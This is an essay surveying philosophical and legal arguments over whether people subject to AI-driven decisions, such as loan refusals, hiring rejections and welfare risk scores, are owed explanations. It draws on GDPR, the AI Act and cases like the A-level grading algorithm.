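When a bank uses a model to refuse a woman a loan, the bank has already relied on the model, so she isn't deciding whether to rely on it. She may still think the bank owes her an explanation, even if the model is nearly always right.

### Two views of a just procedure

Whether she is right depends partly on what makes a procedure just. On an outcome-based view, which Buijsman traces to the philosopher John Rawls, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Defence lawyers and impartial judges matter because they make verdicts more accurate. Even a mistaken conviction is justified on this view if the court followed the procedure.

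On a procedural view, the way a court treats a defendant also matters in itself. Buijsman quotes Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants must have the chance to speak and present evidence even when the court would reach the right verdict anyway. Suppose software that read only the police file gave the right verdict 99% of the time, while juries did so 95% of the time. An outcome-based view would favour the software, at least if its mistakes were no worse than the juries'. On a procedural view, a man the software convicted without a hearing would have grounds for complaint even if he was guilty.

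A defendant can't answer the case against him unless he knows what it is. His right to be heard therefore gives him a claim to know the charges and the evidence, but not obviously a claim to an explanation of every step by which the software weighed them.

### Self-advocacy, autonomy and legitimacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests under a system of rules. People need this ability before a decision, to work out how to achieve their goals, and afterwards, to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. In one of her examples, which Huang and Grote discuss, hiring software that used a personality test rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs. A discrimination lawsuit claimed that the test was irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health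 conditions. Nobody could have made that claim without knowing that the test had counted against him.

Vaassen's argument, as Buijsman summarizes it, concerns people's ability to shape their own lives. If a woman who wants a mortgage in five years doesn't know what lenders look for, she can't tell whether to pay off her debts first or find a better-paid job. She might get the mortgage anyway, but she would have less control over her life than if she could have planned for it.

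Governments and companies gain power over people by using AI to make decisions about them. Seth Lazar argues that this power is democratically legitimate only if they have proper authority for it and follow proper procedures in using it, even when the results are good. He thinks explanations are needed to keep this power in check.

These arguments require different information, and none requires the whole computation. The woman planning for a mortgage needs to know the lender's rules in advance, Behm needed to know what had counted against him, and citizens who question a government's authority need to know who approved a system and for what purpose. Buijsman thinks that publishing a system's goals, error rates and known biases would help people object to the system as a whole. But a person who wants to challenge the reasoning behind a decision about herself needs to know what that reasoning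 was.

### Why good outcomes may require explanations

Someone who cares only about outcomes may reject all of these arguments. Buijsman argues that such a person should still want explanations, because a procedure gives better results over time if people can contest and correct its mistakes.

People can find some mistakes without an explanation. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She could find the mistake if the bank showed her its records. But mistakes can also occur when all the records are correct. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. To object, he would have to learn that his diet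 raised the prediction, and he would need to know a good deal of medicine.

Developers also have to stop mistakes from recurring. Sometimes they can guess the cause from the outputs, as when Tesla's driving software slowed cars because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Buijsman expects many mistakes to be subtler and thinks explanations would allow more targeted repairs, although he admits that changing a network's internal parameters can have unintended effects. He also concedes that nobody could object to an opaque system on the basis of outcomes if it gave better results despite these problems. His argument therefore depends on how many mistakes explanations would help people correct.

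### Explanations for contesting a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision in future. Counterfactual explanations are better suited to recourse. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. The employer could mention only the experience and still be telling the truth. That explanation would help him plan, but it would conceal his best ground for complaint.

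Asking about race alone may not be enough to rule out discrimination. A model that rejects a black woman might also have rejected her if she had been a white woman or a black man, but not if she had been a white man. Someone would have to check every combination of changes, of which there are 7 for three yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own what-if questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number of questions would be limited, because someone who could ask any number might reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. This would cost more than sending automatic explanations, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

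### Explaining the decision but not the model

Buijsman doubts that current methods can provide the explanations he wants, so strictly requiring them would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. He proposes instead that somebody must be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the model. This is possible if the model does a different job from the person who decides. For example, one system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the doctor to decide whether the patient has sepsis. She can then use the test results to explain her diagnosis.

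In another of his examples, a health insurer uses a model to score claims and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees review the rest without the model and approve many of them. So an employee can explain any rejection, and nobody needs to contest a payment.

The model can still treat people unfairly in ways the employee's explanation leaves out. Suppose it sends most claims from one district to employees and approves most claims from elsewhere. An employee may have a good reason for every rejection, but equally weak claims from other districts would have been approved without review. Someone would have to compare how the model treats different districts to discover this.

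### The bank-loan case

Defenders of justifiability ask whether good reasons support a decision, not what produced it. Some of them think that comparing how a model treats similar people makes explanations of the model unnecessary. They imagine Sam, a black loan applicant with a credit score of 680. A model recommends rejecting him, and a second model gives as the reason that his score is below 720. The banker finds this reasonable and agrees. But the first model recommends rejecting similar white applicants only if they score below 660.

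| Credit score | Black applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 680 | Rejected | Approved |
| 740 | Approved | Approved |

Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so Sam can't see anything wrong with the reason he receives. An auditor who compared the bank's stated reasons across many applicants could find the two thresholds without looking inside the model. On this view, Sam has a complaint because the bank's reasons are inconsistent, however the model reached its decision.

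In another version of the case, only the model is unfair. A banker rejects everyone who scores below 700 and gives that as her reason. She doesn't know that the model uses a threshold of 710 for Indian applicants. No Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710, so every applicant has received the decision her rule requires, and the defenders conclude that the procedure was fair. If an Indian applicant scored 705, the banker could notice that the model's recommendation broke her rule, and approve the loan.

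This depends on the banker checking each recommendation against her rule, and the experiments on reliance give little reason to assume she always would. Knowing about the 710 threshold would let the bank remove it before it harmed anyone. The model's workings can therefore matter even if the bank has treated everyone fairly so far.

The same defenders argue that a model's use of race need not make a procedure unfair, even if the results are unjust. Past discrimination has affected people's wealth and investments, so race may help predict repayment even after the model accounts for income and education. Huang and Grote hold that an applicant who would have succeeded if he had been white has grounds to demand a review. The review could consider whether accuracy is a good enough reason for using race, but Sam can ask for one only if he knows race made a difference.

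### Whether models face a higher standard than people

People accept a banker's reasons for a decision without inspecting her brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many proposals would require models to be more transparent than human decision-makers have ever been. A judge can give reasons for a sentence without knowing everything that influenced her, and research suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly. People may also accept a reason without considering whether it is good. In one experiment, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if he added "because I have to make copies".

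Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of models should resemble the reasons people give one another. For example, a car insurer might tell a driver that she would have paid less if she had driven less at night. They think the standard for these explanations should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. An explanation in terms of reasons would be that the plane's software pushed the nose down because it "believed" that the plane was climbing. That leaves out the software's heavy reliance on one sensor, which had malfunctioned. Software is much easier to examine and redesign than a brain, so they argue that people are more responsible for what software does and should hold it to a higher standard.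 They add that some neural networks respond to features that have no equivalent in ordinary language, so nobody can faithfully restate those features as reasons.

The crash shows that investigators need technical explanations, but it doesn't show that everyone affected by a decision needs them. A rejected loan applicant would learn little from a description of a network's design.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gives a better reason for treating models differently. Human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, and people have long experience of how human judgment goes wrong. Models differ widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. This is a good reason to examine models more closely than people. But some of that examination can be testing, so the need for it does not by itself give each applicant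 a claim to an explanation.

### Rights under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Where the regulation allows such decisions, Article 22, which Huang and Grote quote, requires that a person at least be able to have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Zerilli and colleagues point out that this passage isn't binding. They worried in 2019 that the word "explanation" was vague enough to include a model's inner workings.

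An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog argues that public authorities should give the same kind of explanation for decisions made using AI as for human decisions. An applicant would also learn how to reapply, whom to contact and how to appeal. The authority would remain fully responsible for the decision, which people could question in ordinary language. Like Buijsman's proposal, this would require an official to be able to defend the decision without describing the model.

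Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also sets transparency rules, but they are meant to give the organizations that use a high-risk system enough information to interpret its outputs. A person affected by those outputs may need quite different information.

### Dependence on experts and officials

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, argues that technical information mainly gives power to AI experts. Most citizens can't interpret it, and officials often can't either, so both depend on specialists, many of whom work for the companies that build the systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports about children's safety to investigate, and the county has been unusually open about the model's data and methods. Researchers have used this information to study whether the model is biased against black or poor families, and they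 disagree. According to Pamuk, county officials have not publicly justified the choices behind the model to the families it affects most.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to understand, but Pamuk thinks they make people dependent on the state. Parents who learn that a model would have rated their child as safer if the family had lived elsewhere might feel they had to move, without knowing whether the child would actually be safer. Although the explanation would help them influence the outcome, it would also give the state more power over how they live.

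Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system in public, including what it predicts, which errors they are willing to risk and who gains or loses from it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government cancelled A-level exams, which help decide university places, and used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had their grades reduced most. Officials explained that they had designed the algorithm to limit grade inflation and keep average grades similar to past years'. People didn't need to follow the calculations to see how this aim had led to the results. After protests, the head of the exams regulator resigned.

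A student could not learn from a public justification of this kind whether her own grade was based on a mistake in her school's records. She would also need information about her own case.

### Accepting a decision and believing an output

Most of these arguments are about whether a decision is acceptable, not whether the model's output is true. Sam might believe the bank's estimate of his chance of defaulting but refuse to accept a decision that depended on his race. Conversely, a student may accept a failing grade from a fair exam and still believe she knows the subject.

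*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that people need to know a system's goals and values to decide whether to accept or contest its decisions. It cites a project in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food and chose which values it should prioritize, such as shorter travel times or helping people on low incomes. This made them more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. Their acceptance is not evidence that the algorithm estimated travel times or incomes correctly.

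The right to contest decisions can also support belief in the decisions that stand, because it corrects some mistakes. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them by mistake, and never reverses a correct refusal. If it gives no reasons, perhaps 10 of the 100 get their refusals reversed. Of the remaining 990 refusals, 90 are mistaken, or about 9%. If the bank gives reasons and 60 do, only 40 of the remaining 940 are mistaken, or about 4%. Someone who knows this has more reason to believe that a remaining refusal is correct. But if the bank gives reasons and never reverses a decision, 10% of its refusals will still be mistaken.
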